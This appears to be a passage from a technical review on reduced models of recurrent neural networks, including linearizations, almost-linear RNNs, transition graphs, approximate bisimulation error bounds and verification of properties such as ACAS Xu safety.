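Smith and colleagues expected their model to fail for networks whose dynamics don't consist of switching between linearizations around fixed points. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes such networks, trained on a similar integration task. Their activity didn't follow slow or fixed points. The networks had unstable fixed points with oscillating directions, but didn't use them, at least directly, to remember the accumulated input. A fixed-point search on such a network still returns points and eigenvalues, and only checking the resulting error would show that they don't explain the memory.

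Later switching models have moved towards fitting neural data directly. The survey *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* describes two. Hu and colleagues' gpSLDS (2024) refines the division into linear modes during fitting. Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues' DynCL (2025) learns a set of stable linear rules without a generative recurrent network, using contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell matching pairs of data from mismatched ones. Methods that bound the error of a linearized model come from verification and control instead.

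### Treating the error as a disturbance

To make a linearized model sound, one finds an upper limit d on its one-step error over a whole set of states and inputs, and adds a disturbance of that size:

z⁺ = G(z, u) + w, with every component of w between −d and d.

Like the one-unit model with a disturbance, this model simulates the network with ε = 0 as long as the state stays in the set where d is valid.

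The disturbed model can also be used to prove that the network's state stays in the region. It is enough to show that every trajectory of the disturbed model from the initial set stays there. The model can reproduce every step of the network that starts in the region, including one that ends outside it, so if a network trajectory left the region, a model trajectory would leave too.

The disturbance still accumulates along slow directions, but the model tracks each direction separately. For example, suppose two independent directions have eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.5, and the disturbance at each step is at most 0.001 in the first and 0.02 in the second. In the long run, the accumulated disturbance is at most 0.1 in the first direction and 0.04 in the second. A bound that uses the same contraction rate λ and error d for both directions must use λ = 0.99 and d = 0.02, which gives a bound of 2.

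*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) derives a disturbed linear model directly from a neural network. It uses a method called CROWN to pass linear upper and lower bounds through the network's layers, and forces the two bounds to have the same slope. This gives one linear rule plus an interval that contains the remaining error. The slope is chosen for the whole set under study, unlike a Jacobian, which is computed at a single point.

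*GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) computes sound bounds on the Taylor remainder, in state and input together, along a planned trajectory. The method handles systems with up to 168 state variables and can recompute its control policy up to 67 times per second. It works at this size because it needs bounds only near this trajectory, where a feedback controller keeps the system. A trained network has no such controller, so its linearizations have to cover every state that the task's inputs can produce.

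### Certifying the error over a region

In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) approximate a known system f by a feedforward network N and prove that no component of f(x) − N(x) exceeds a chosen limit anywhere in a whole region. This limit is the one-step error d for a discrete-time system and an error in the rate of change for a continuous-time one.

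The method works on boxes, which together cover the region:

1. For a box with centre c, replace f by its linearization at c plus an interval that contains the Taylor remainder. If f has second derivatives, their largest size in the box determines the interval.
2. If the interval is wider than d, split the box in two and start again with each half.
3. Otherwise, use Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, to search the box for a state where N could differ from f by more than d, given the linearization and the interval.
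4. If there is no such state, the box is certified. If there is one, evaluate f itself there. When the true error exceeds d, the state is a real counterexample, and when it doesn't, the interval was too loose and the box has to be split.

The linearization turns a nonlinear comparison into one that a network verifier can handle. The method treats each output separately and splits a box along the variable that contributes most to the Taylor error, so it rarely splits along variables that act linearly. Different processors can work on different boxes.

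Mathiesen and colleagues compared it with an older approach based on dReal, a solver that reasons about the nonlinear equations directly. These results are for approximating networks with three layers of 64 units:

| System | Variables | d | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.007 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 0.012 | 19 s | over 1 hour |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 0.25 | 49 s | over 1 hour |
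| Steam governor | 3 | 0.06 | 69 s | over 1 hour |

The largest system, a spacecraft with five state variables and two control inputs, took 95 seconds. The method treats the control inputs as two more dimensions of each box, and the same approach would work for the inputs of a recurrent network.

In another test, a network learned to map the starting state of a two-variable system to its next 50 states. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045. With an allowed error of 0.1, the method certified 99.03% of the region in 163 seconds and found two starting states near a corner where the error exceeded 0.1. Mathiesen and colleagues note that training data often underrepresent corners. A test set with the same gap could easily have missed these failures.

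The test closest to explaining a trained network compared two neural networks. The larger had five layers of 1,024 units and had learned to compute one time step of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. The smaller had five layers of 128 units and had learned to imitate the larger. ReLU networks lack the second derivatives that the Taylor interval requires, so Mathiesen and colleagues obtained the linear bounds from CROWN. For d = 0.6, on a region 60 units wide in each variable, checking about 3.5 million boxes took 89 hours and 13 minutes.

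That result bounds the error for only a single step. Nearby trajectories of a chaotic system separate, so an error of up to 0.6 per step can soon put the two networks in quite different states. The disturbed model remains sound, but its set of possible states may grow until the model rules out very little.

### Extending the method to a hidden state

The larger network in that test had more than four million weights but only three inputs. A recurrent network with 100 units has 100 state variables, far too many to split a box even once along each. For some networks, though, the structure makes splitting unnecessary.

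In a simple tanh network, each unit's linearization error depends on the state and input only through the number s. If the allowed states and inputs form a region with flat sides, two linear programs (optimizations of a linear function under linear constraints) give the smallest and largest values of s. The unit's largest error is then the maximum of a function of one variable between those values. With 100 units and nine fixed points, 1,800 linear programs are enough to compute d exactly.

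d may still be useless if the region is large. Suppose that a unit has 100 incoming weights of size 0.1 and a total input of 0 at the fixed point. If every state component can differ from the fixed point by 1, then s can reach 10, where the linear rule gives the unit a value of 10 and the network gives it a value of almost 1. If the components can differ by only 0.05, s is at most 0.5 and the error is below 0.1. A useful d therefore requires a tight set that contains every state the network can reach.

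Finding that set is difficult for gated networks. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies the simplest method, which keeps an interval for each state variable and updates it at each step. The intervals form a box, and if the dynamics rotate the state, each new box has to enclose a tilted copy of the old one. In a two-variable example, the dynamics multiply all distances by 0.85 per step, but the box grows by a factor of 1.2. After 50 steps, the box extends to about 23,000 times the size of the largest input, although the state never exceeds 5 times that size.

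Xie and Alanwar also constructed a contracting LSTM with two units whose boxes eventually become at least 0.94 wide, however small the range of inputs. In the gated networks they trained, the boxes stopped being informative after a few dozen tokens. Zonotopes, which are linear images of a cube and can tilt with the dynamics, stayed informative longer when they could have more sides.

An affine reduced model has the advantage of mapping a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. The nearest-point model loses this advantage when a zonotope crosses a boundary between its regions. One then has to follow a separate piece for each region's affine rule, and the number of pieces can grow at every step.

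Gated networks also lack the structure that makes d easy to compute for a simple tanh network, since they multiply gates by states and each unit depends on several sums. CROWN bounds and splitting are the natural choice for them. If G is affine within a box, Marabou isn't needed, because the difference between G and the linearization at the box's centre is also affine and is therefore largest at a corner. Adding the remainder interval to that largest difference gives the limit.

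Reducing the number of variables would help most. If a matrix P maps a small state z to a full network state, d is the largest size of F(Pz, u) − P G(z, u), and the boxes have to cover only z and u. The Lorenz test gives a rough idea of how much computation the check would take for a model with three variables. If the inputs take only a few values, as in the 3-bit task with its 27 combinations of pulses, one can run the check once for each value.

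This shortcut requires a contraction rate below 1 in the region, so that the network pulls its state back towards states of the form Pz. The ordinary GRU in the memory task is a plausible candidate, because its corners are stable and one could look for a contracting region around each. The co-trained GRU fits its linear model much better on average but is harder to bound, because with an eigenvalue of 0.975 the long-run factor 1/(1 − λ) is at least 40.

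## Piecewise-linear models and their transition graphs

Each linear rule of a ReLU network is exact throughout its region, unlike a linearization around a fixed point. One can therefore describe the network by its regions, the rule in each, and a graph of the transitions between them.

### Almost-linear networks

To keep the number of regions small, Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, introduced almost-linear networks, which apply the ReLU to only a few units. The update is

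z⁺ = Az + Wφ(z) + h,

where A is a diagonal matrix, W is a full matrix and h is a constant vector. If the state has M components, φ leaves the first M − P of them unchanged and applies the ReLU to the last P. An external input adds a term Bu.

At any state, each of the P ReLU units is either active, if its component is positive, or inactive. On the region where this pattern stays the same, the update is exactly affine:

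z⁺ = (A + WD)z + h.

D is a diagonal matrix with a 0 for each inactive unit and a 1 everywhere else. P units allow up to 2^P patterns, so there are at most 8 regions for P = 3 and 1,024 for P = 10. The region boundaries lie where one of the last P components is zero, regardless of the weights.

Each region has one candidate for a fixed point,

z* = (I − A − WD)⁻¹h,

provided that the inverse exists. If z* lies in the region, it is a fixed point of the network. If it lies outside, Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, call it virtual, and the region contains no fixed point. Checking every region gives a complete list of fixed points. For P = 10 this takes 1,024 small linear systems, but the number doubles with each further ReLU unit. For larger networks, Brändle and colleagues point to a heuristic search that starts each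 new attempt from the last virtual fixed point. It is much faster but may miss some fixed points.

The smallest example has one unit:

z⁺ = 0.5z − ReLU(z) + 0.2, with z between −1 and 1.

For positive z, the rule is z⁺ = −0.5z + 0.2, which has a fixed point at about 0.133. For zero or negative z, the rule is z⁺ = 0.5z + 0.2. Its candidate fixed point, 0.4, is virtual because it lies in the positive region. Negative states still move towards 0.4 until they leave the negative region.

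### The trained system or a model of it

An almost-linear network can itself be the trained system F. *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (2026) trains such networks directly on sequence tasks and identifies operations such as gating from their linear rules. Those rules describe F exactly, so the only thing left to simplify is how F moves between regions.

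A piecewise-linear network can also serve as a reduced model G of another network, as the switching model of Smith and colleagues does. The rules are then exact for G only, and one still has to bound the one-step error d. For the one-bit memory x⁺ = tanh(2x + u), a natural candidate is

z⁺ = min(1, max(−1, 2z + u)),

which two ReLU units can compute. Without input it has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1, each in its own region. Both systems apply a function to the same sum, so d is at most 1 − tanh 1, or 0.24, for every state and input.

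Under the hold, set and reset commands, this model's state is exactly 1 or −1 from the first step on, so it behaves like the two-state automaton. The network's state stays between 0.8 and 1 in absolute value, which gives ε = 0.2 if both systems start in the same range. Without input, neither map changes the sign of the state, so the model settles on the same side as the network from every starting state. The two then stay within 0.3 of each other.

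Brenner and colleagues designed almost-linear networks for a third situation, in which the original system is known only from recorded data. No bound over all states is possible in this situation, and a model that fits the data better can reproduce the system's dynamics worse. Herz, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026), in *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes*, took 12 almost-linear networks trained on the chaotic Lorenz system and tuned them further to make short windows of data more probable. The tuned networks fit held-out windows better, but their largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby trajectories separate, fell from about the right value to far below it, so they were much too stable.

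### Merging the regions of a trained network

With many ReLU units, the graph of regions is hard to read. With few, training often fails. Tamura and Tanaka therefore train a network with 10 ReLU units, the parent, and reduce it afterwards:

1. Run the parent and record the regions it visits and the crossings between them.
2. Compute the fixed points and mark the regions that contain one.
3. Replace the ReLU of one unit by the identity, so that its boundary disappears and regions that differed only in that unit merge. Reject the change if it would merge two regions with different fixed points.
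4. Repeat this for every combination of units, which gives a tree of smaller and smaller graphs.
5. Choose among the smallest graphs and retrain the corresponding networks.

The search through all combinations is cheap. It took a median of 0.2 seconds for 10 units and 10.2 seconds for 14.

The number of fixed points sets a lower limit on the size of the graph. If the inverse in the formula for z* exists, a region contains at most one fixed point. A model that reproduces Q separate fixed points, none of them on a boundary, therefore needs at least Q regions. Since P ReLU units give at most 2^P regions, P must be at least log₂ Q, rounded up. For example, five fixed points require at least five regions and at least three units.

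This lower bound isn't always attainable. The Dadras system is chaotic and has five fixed points, but the smallest models of it that Tamura and Tanaka observed had a sixth region with no fixed point. The bound also doesn't cover line attractors, because the inverse doesn't exist there and a single region can contain a whole line of fixed points.

Retraining starts from the parent's weights. The chosen units change gradually from ReLU to linear over 200 epochs, or 200 optimization steps in the memory tasks. The parent acts as a teacher, with a loss that penalizes differences between the two networks' states and between the signs of the remaining ReLU units.

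Tamura and Tanaka tested the procedure on the Dadras system, on three Chua systems, whose chaotic trajectories wind around several centres called scrolls, and on flip-flop memory tasks. All networks had 20 state variables, and each setting used 30 random seeds. The table gives approximate rates of success at producing a minimal model:

| Task | Fixed points | Direct training | Reduction and retraining |
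|---|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 5 | 23% | 82% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 7 | 3% | 49% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 9 | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras | 5 | 0% | 15% |
| 2-bit memory | 9 | 48% | 92% |
| 3-bit memory | 27 | 29% | 78% |

A parent that yielded no suitable graph counted as a failure. This explains much of the low success on the two hardest tasks, where only 5 and 8 of the 30 parents yielded one. About half of the retrainings for those parents succeeded.

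The graphs contain useful information about the parent. When Tamura and Tanaka linearized the same number of units but chose sets that weren't in the tree, retraining succeeded much less often. They also estimate that, on four of the six tasks, the whole procedure takes 2.7 to 4.3 times less computation than searching for a small network by direct training.

### Why the retrained network doesn't explain its parent

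The procedure finds small networks that do the task, but it doesn't establish an approximate simulation between the parent network and the smaller one. The first reason is that the graph contains only crossings that occurred in a run. In the memory tasks, each channel receives a pulse on 2% of steps, so all three channels of the 3-bit task receive one at the same time only once in 125,000 steps, on average. A graph from a much shorter run will usually lack the crossings that a triple pulse causes.

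Merging doesn't add to this problem, because every arrow in the parent's graph either becomes an arrow in the merged graph or lies inside one of its nodes. If the parent's graph contained every possible crossing, the merged graph would also be a sound description of the parent's dynamics.

The second gap is between the merged graph and the retrained network. Where unit j was inactive, linearizing it changes the next state by |z_j| times the length of the j-th column of W, which can be large. Retraining then changes the other weights as well.

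Tamura and Tanaka note that retraining need not reproduce the merged graph, and some of their Chua networks ended up with a different one. The retrained memory networks also differed from their parents in their fixed points. In the 2-bit task, they had about 55% of the saddles that an ideal solution would have, compared with 37% for the parents. In the 3-bit task, they had 41%, compared with 28%. By this measure the retrained networks were closer to the ideal than their parents, although they generally made more errors on the task. Because of this difference, an analysis of the retrained networks' saddles would not describe the parents correctly.

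One could still compare the two networks after retraining, and their one-step error is easy to compute. Both networks have the same 20 variables and the same possible boundaries, so the difference between their updates is affine on each of the parent's regions. If each variable has a fixed allowed range, the largest difference in each component occurs at a corner determined by the signs of the coefficients. With 1,024 regions and 20 components, about 20,000 short calculations give d exactly.

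Getting from d to a bound ε for all later steps is harder, because neither the chaotic nor the memory parent networks contract over their whole state space. The memory networks would need separate ranges around the stored values, as the one-bit memory did. For the chaotic networks, a bound could hold for only a limited number of steps.

### Observed and sound graphs

The one-unit map z⁺ = 0.5z − ReLU(z) + 0.2 shows how much an observed graph can leave out. If a state is above 0 and at most 0.2, the next state is at least 0.1 and below 0.2, so the run stays positive forever. A graph built from any number of such runs has a single node with an arrow to itself. It also passes the test for minimality because it has one region for one fixed point.

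Linearizing the only ReLU unit gives z⁺ = −0.5z + 0.2, which reproduces all these runs exactly. But 0.8 is also an allowed state, and from there the network moves to −0.2, in a region missing from the graph. The linear model is wrong in that region. From −1, for example, the network goes to −0.3 and the linear model to 0.7.

A sound graph has an arrow from one region to another, or back to itself, whenever any allowed state in the first can move to the second. The positive region, from 0 to 1, and the negative region, from −1 to 0, each map onto the range from −0.3 to 0.2, so each needs an arrow to both regions. Every run of the network now follows a path in the graph.

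For a larger almost-linear network, a linear program can determine whether the state can move from one region to another in one step, because the regions, the update rule within each region, and the limits on states and inputs are all linear. With 10 ReLU units there are about a million pairs of regions, and the linear program for each pair has 20 state variables plus the inputs. Solving them all takes a lot of computation but is feasible.

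Making the graph sound adds a path that stays in the negative region forever, which the network never does. After one step the network's state is at least −0.3, and a negative state no lower than −0.3 moves to 0.05 or higher. Every state from the second step on is therefore positive, but the graph isn't enough to prove this. The arrow from the negative region to itself comes only from states at or below −0.4, which the network can start in but never return to. The graph allows this arrow to repeat because it doesn't record where in a region the state is.

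Splitting the regions at −0.4 and 0.4, the two states that map to 0, removes the false path:

| Cell | Next states | Next cell |
|---|---|---|
| A: −1 to −0.4 | −0.3 to 0 | B |
| B: above −0.4, up to 0 | above 0, up to 0.2 | C |
| C: above 0, below 0.4 | above 0, below 0.2 | C |
| D: 0.4 to 1 | −0.3 to 0 | B |

Each cell now has exactly one successor, and every path reaches C by the second step and stays there. If each cell outputs its midpoint, the relation that pairs every state with its cell is an approximate bisimulation with ε = 0.3, half the width of the widest cells. One round of splitting is enough here because no allowed state maps to −0.4 or 0.4. In general, the new boundaries require further splits, and the process may never end.

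### Graphs computed from reachable sets

For networks that aren't piecewise linear, or have too many regions, one can choose the cells freely and compute the arrows with a verification tool. Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models* for trained networks that predict a system's next state. They divide the working range into boxes, with more boxes where there are more data. For each box, the tool computes a set that contains every next state under all allowed inputs, and the box gets an arrow to every box that this set touches. The resulting graph includes every real transition, though it may also include false ones because the computed set can be larger than the true set of next states.

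Yang and colleagues encountered the same false loops as in the one-unit example. If the state needs several steps to cross a box, the box has an arrow to itself, so the graph allows the state to stay there forever. They delete such loops using sampled runs, assuming that a run stays in a box for only a limited number of steps unless the box contains a set that the system can't leave.

In the one-unit example, this would delete the arrow from the negative region to itself, because no run has more than two negative states in a row. The graph would then correctly show that every run turns positive. But it would omit the real move from −1 to −0.3, and so wrongly imply that a negative state always becomes positive at the next step. Splitting the negative region keeps that move while removing the false path that stays negative forever.

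A second study, *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems* (Yang, Mo and Xiang, 2024), modelled handwriting with a separate small network for each region. For one shape it merged 37 regions into 12, then built a graph with 11 cells. The small networks had a mean squared error about four times that of a single large network, but training took 0.6 milliseconds instead of 27.

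They checked three formulas on this graph. Two were statements that the system can make certain moves, and both were true of the graph. The third, that the next cell is always cell 4, was false. None of these results carries over to the networks, because the graph simulates the networks but they do not simulate it. Only a true statement about all the graph's paths would carry over.

A sound graph of a reduced model can be extended to cover the original network. If the network F and the reduced model G have the same state variables and differ by at most d in one step, enlarging every computed set of next states by d on each side gives a graph that is sound for F. The extra arrows account for the error, like the disturbance added to a linearized model, so the method doesn't require contraction.

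In the four-cell graph, the next states of B start at exactly 0, so any positive d brings back a false loop at B. Moving the splits from ±0.4 to ±0.35 removes this loop when d = 0.02. Cells A and D then lead to B or C, while B and C lead only to C. The state is therefore positive from the second step on for every network whose update is within 0.02 of the one-unit map on the allowed range.

### Error bounds across region boundaries

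The graph shows which regions a network can visit. Bounding the difference between outputs also requires a simulation function that still works when the systems cross between regions. Girard and colleagues developed such functions for hybrid systems, which have several modes, each with its own continuous dynamics, and conditions for switching between them. The continuous-time networks of Brändle and colleagues are hybrid systems in this sense. Their state follows an explicit formula between crossings, and the program finds the next crossing time by solving for when a ReLU component reaches zero.

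The method uses a simulation function V_r and a limit β_r for each mode r. It pairs a state of the network with a state of the reduced model if both are in mode r and V_r is at most β_r. This relation is an approximate simulation if four conditions hold:

1. The reduced model is allowed in mode r at every state paired with one where the network is allowed in that mode.
2. The reduced model can switch from every state paired with one where the network can switch.
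3. After a switch, the reduced model has a next state for which V is within the limit of the new mode.
4. Each initial state of the network has a partner within the limit of its mode.

The precision ε is the largest of the limits β_r.

The first two conditions mean that the reduced model's regions have to overlap near the boundaries, and the model can follow either region's rule in the overlap. This lets the reduced model match the network even if it crosses a boundary a step before or after the network does, but it also makes the reduced model nondeterministic. Herz and colleagues made the switching in one of their models random for a statistical reason, because several rules may be plausible near a boundary.

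The third condition links the limits to each other, and sometimes no finite limits satisfy it. Girard and colleagues identify three cases where one can compute suitable limits. In the first, the graph of modes has no cycles, so one can work through the modes in order. In the second, the state after a switch doesn't depend on the state before it. In the third, switching never increases V, and the same limit works for every mode.

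Their example, a robot with six modes, belongs to the third case. Each mode had six variables, which they reduced to the two coordinates of the robot's position, with a precision of 0.4. Computing all reachable states did not terminate for the full system but did for the reduced one. Together with the precision, the result proved that the robot always stays in a ring around the origin.

The theorem requires both systems to have the same modes and the same switches between them. A model with merged regions can still meet this requirement if one lists its merged region once for each original region, with the same rule each time.

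For a piecewise-linear network in discrete time, the conditions become simple inequalities. Let λ_r be the largest factor by which the network's rule in region r stretches differences, and let d_r be the reduced model's one-step error there, including the overlap. For every arrow from region r to region s in a sound graph, one needs

β_s ≥ λ_rβ_r + d_r.

If the errors are positive, finite limits exist exactly when the product of the factors λ around every cycle is below 1. A region can therefore stretch differences, as long as the other regions on each cycle through it shrink them enough.

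Suppose, for example, that a network has a stable region with λ = 0.5 and a transit region with λ = 1.5, and that d = 0.01 in both. The state can stay in the stable region or move to the transit region, from which it always returns after one step. The limits 0.1 for the stable region and 0.06 for the transit region satisfy all the inequalities, so ε = 0.1. A bound that used λ = 1.5 in both regions would grow indefinitely.

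If the graph contained a false arrow from the transit region to itself, the product for that cycle would be 1.5 and no finite limits would exist. False arrows can therefore prevent an error bound as well as a safety proof. A region that contains an unstable fixed point has a real arrow to itself, because a state at the fixed point stays there. The minimal memory networks of Tamura and Tanaka have such regions around their saddles. A bound for these networks would have to exclude the states near the saddles, which requires restricting the inputs.

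### Optimizing the cells

With a fixed number of cells, some arrangements produce fewer false paths than others. In *S³*, Peper, Gast and colleagues (2026) use optimization to look for a good one. They start from a known system without free inputs, such as a machine together with its neural controller, and cover its state space with a grid whose spacing can vary. They again compute the arrows from reachable sets, linearizing the system at each cell's centre and bounding the error. The graph therefore simulates the system whatever spacing results from the optimization.

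Peper and colleagues measure the distance from a state to the nearest point of a cell, so the graph simulates the system with an error ε of zero, however large the cells are. If each cell had a single output, such as its midpoint, ε would also have to include the distance from that output to the edge of the cell.

They want to reduce the reverse error, which is the smallest distance within which the system can follow every path of the graph from a suitably chosen starting state. In the one-unit example, the sound graph with two regions has a reverse error of 0.133, because a path can stay in the negative region while the network settles at 0.133. The four-cell graph has a reverse error of 0.

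The reverse error is slow to compute, and ordinary gradient methods can't minimize it, so S³ replaces it with a smooth estimate. From each cell, the method follows a box for a few steps and enlarges it each time to allow for the grid. At each step, it adds the box's radius to the distance between the box's centre and the true trajectory that starts at the cell's centre. It then combines these sums over all steps and cells with a smooth maximum and adjusts the grid spacing by gradient descent.

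The tests used a two-variable spiral, a three-variable model of a steered vehicle, and a car that a neural controller drives up a hill. On 100 random grids per system, the correlation between the estimate and the true worst-case reverse error was 0.68 to 0.88 over one step and 0.47 to 0.74 over five steps. The estimate took about 0.01 seconds to compute, while the true value took 2 to 84 seconds.

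Peper and colleagues compared the optimized grids with two older approaches. Counterexample-guided refinement checks a property on the graph, looks for paths that violate it but are false, and splits the cells along them, much as the split at −0.4 did above. The other approach picks a single cell shape for the whole grid. The table shows how often each graph could prove the required property, as a share of the states for which it is true. These results are for the finer of the two grids tested:

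| System | Counterexample-guided refinement | Single cell shape | S³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 0.939 | 0.928 | 0.932 |
| Vehicle | 0.452 | 0.806 | 0.786 |
| Hill car | 0.436 | 0.276 | 0.300 |

S³ wasn't the best in any row, though it had the highest share on the coarser grid for the vehicle and the car. In the six comparisons, it never had the lowest worst-case reverse error, which is the quantity it estimates, but it had the lowest or joint lowest average reverse error in five. It was much faster than counterexample-guided refinement in every test. For the hill car, even the best graph gave a proof of reaching the top for fewer than half of the states from which the car does reach it.

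The vehicle's finer grid had a million cells and took 18 minutes to build, optimize and check. A grid for an almost-linear network with 20 state variables would have about as many cells even if it split each variable's range into only two parts. The network's rule is affine within each region, so there is no linearization error to bound, but this doesn't reduce the number of cells. Tamura and Tanaka's procedure doesn't reduce it either, because it merges regions but keeps all 20 variables.

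## Checking a property through the reduced model

A reduced model can help prove that a network is safe, but only as part of a longer argument, much of which concerns the network itself.

### The procedure

1. Fix the sets: the initial states, the inputs that may arrive at each step, the unsafe outputs, and a region of states in which the relation is to hold.
2. Prove that the network can't leave the region when it starts in the initial set and receives allowed inputs.
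3. Certify the relation. The usual way is to bound the one-step error d and the contraction rate λ over the region, and derive ε from them.
4. Enlarge the unsafe set by ε.
5. Check whether the reduced model can reach the enlarged set.
6. If it can't, the network is safe. If it can, take the input sequence that leads there and run the network on it.

Suppose the one-unit memory x⁺ = tanh(2x + u) starts at its upper fixed point, 0.9575, receives inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, and must keep its output at or above 0.93. It can't leave the range from 0.8 to 1, and on that range its linearization at the fixed point has ε = 0.021, so the enlarged unsafe set contains everything below 0.951. Under a steady input of −0.1, the linear model falls to 0.9475 and the check fails. This is a false alarm, because the network settles at 0.946 under the same input, which is above the 0.93 limit.

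The bound was loose because it covered states that the network never visits from this start. The network also can't leave the smaller range from 0.94 to 1, where d is only about 0.0025. This gives ε = 0.003 and moves the edge of the enlarged unsafe set to 0.933. The linear model stays above that, so the network is safe. If the requirement had been an output of at least 0.95, running the network would have exposed a real violation.

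A suspected violation is easy to test because running the network on one input sequence takes little computation. But if it is a false alarm, the test shows only that this sequence is safe, and others may still lead to unsafe outputs. Proving the network safe requires reducing ε, with either a smaller region or a more accurate model, and repeating the check. Samari and colleagues call an abstraction complete if a controller meets a specification on it exactly when it does so on the original system. They call it sound if success on the abstraction guarantees success on the original system, but failure on the abstraction doesn't imply failure on the original. By these definitions, the procedure is sound but not complete when ε is positive.

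### What the detour costs

Steps 2 and 3 require computation on the full network, but only for single updates, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the length of the input sequences. Direct verification usually follows the network through every step of a sequence, so it takes more computation as sequences get longer. Checking the property through the reduced model is therefore most useful when sequences are long or have no fixed length, provided that ε stays small.

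It also becomes cheaper when the same relation serves for several properties. Let T_R be the time needed to certify the relation, T_G the time to check one property on the reduced model, and T_F the time to check it directly. If a fraction p of N properties remains undecided and has to be checked directly after all, the detour saves time when

T_R < N((1 − p)T_F − T_G).

A fast check on the reduced model isn't enough by itself to save computation. If p is close to 1, almost nothing is saved, and if N = 1, all the computation needed to establish the relation is spent on checking a single property.

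### Collision-avoidance networks

The clearest measurements come from feedforward networks. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) tests the idea on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units each. Xiang and Shao replaced 27 of them with networks that had two hidden layers of 10 units each.

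To compute ε, they merged each original network with its replacement. The merged network feeds one input to both, passes the smaller network's values unchanged through the extra layers, and subtracts one output from the other at the end. Its reachable outputs are exactly the possible differences between the two networks' outputs. The computed set may be larger than the true one, so ε is an upper bound on the difference.

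They then checked one property on all 27 pairs. Grouping and adding up their results gives this picture:

| Result | Networks | ε | Direct check, total | Check on small networks, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved safe through the small network | 18 | 0.0013 to 0.0254 | 446 s | 7 s |
| False alarm | 6 | 0.0369 to 0.1838 | 1,783 s | 4 s |
| Unsafe | 3 | 0.0018 to 0.0067 | 9 s | 2 s |

The small networks are about 170 times faster to check, but nine cases still needed a direct check, so the total time fell by 19%, from 2,238 seconds to about 1,805. The six false alarms account for 80% of the direct checking time, so checking the small networks first saved no time on most of the networks where it could have saved the most.

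These totals leave out the time for computing ε, which Xiang and Shao don't report. For this one property, using the reduced model saves time only if computing ε takes less than 16 seconds per network on average. That limit is hard to meet, because the merged network contains the whole original network. Checking further properties over the same set of inputs could reuse ε and make the approach worthwhile.

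### Merging units by their weights

Another approach finds the reduced network and the error bound from the weights alone. In *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, Prabhakar merges two units in the same layer if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total weight from each group of units in the layer before. For example, if one unit receives weights of 1 and 3 from a group and another receives 2 and 2, both totals are 4. Since the units in that group always have equal values, the two units compute the same result and a single unit can replace both.

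This exact reduction doesn't change the network's output. The algorithm starts with large groups of units and splits them until the conditions hold, which always yields the smallest network that this kind of merging can produce. But few trained networks contain units that match exactly.

The approximate version lets biases and totals differ by up to a tolerance, so there may be no single best reduction. In one of Prabhakar's examples, the middle unit of three can be merged with either neighbour, but all three can't be merged together.

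The error bound grows quickly with depth. Let a be the largest layer width times the largest weight, for activation functions such as ReLU and tanh whose slope never exceeds 1. By Prabhakar's recurrence, each layer multiplies the earlier error by 2a and adds a new error b, which is proportional to the tolerance. After k layers, the bound is

b · ((2a)ᵏ − 1)/(2a − 1).

The printed formula has 2/a where the recurrence gives 2a. With 50 units per layer and weights of up to 0.1, 2a is 10, and six layers give a bound of about 111,000b. Prabhakar ran no experiments, so we don't know how much a trained network could shrink at a useful precision.

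### From feedforward to recurrent networks

A feedforward bound compares two networks that receive the same input. One update of a recurrent network is a feedforward computation of the state and the external input, so such a bound can supply d. After that update, however, the network and the reduced model are in different states, so their inputs to the next update differ and the bound doesn't cover it.

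The long-run bound can be much larger than the one-step error. The highest ε among the 18 ACAS Xu networks that were proved safe was 0.0254. If a recurrent network with λ = 0.99 had that one-step error, its long-run bound would be 2.54.

One could instead treat T steps as one feedforward network with T layers. The merged-network method would then give a valid bound for T steps, but the computation would grow with T and the bound would not cover step T + 1. Prabhakar's bound would stay finite for all T only if 2a were below 1. For 100 tanh units, every weight would have to be below 0.005, and such a network loses more than half of any difference between states at every step.

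Reducing the number of state variables also requires the groups to be the same before and after the update, because the units' values at one step are inputs to the next. In a network x⁺ = tanh(Wx + Bu), units can share a group if they have the same input weights and the same total recurrent weight from every group. If the units in each group start with equal values, as they do when every unit starts at zero, they stay equal, and one variable per group reproduces the network exactly.

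### Direct verification of recurrent networks

Whether checking a property through the reduced model is worth the effort also depends on what methods that verify the network directly can do. Most of them prove local robustness, meaning that the network's classification stays the same for all small changes to one recorded sequence. Such a proof covers far fewer inputs than a safety claim about every allowed sequence.

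Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, start from an established method that replaces each activation function with linear upper and lower bounds. These bounds are loosest for a unit whose total input may be either positive or negative. When the method fails, they pick an influential unit of this kind, split its input range in two and try to prove each case separately. For a ReLU unit, splitting at zero eliminates the approximation error.

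They tested 50 samples for each network and increased the allowed perturbation until the basic method failed. The table shows how often splitting then produced a proof:

| Network and data | Steps | Units | Proofs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, images read as sequences | 8 | 16 | 35 of 50 |
| tanh, images read as sequences | 32 | 64 | 4 of 50 |
| tanh, pen strokes | 30 | 16 | 30 of 50 |
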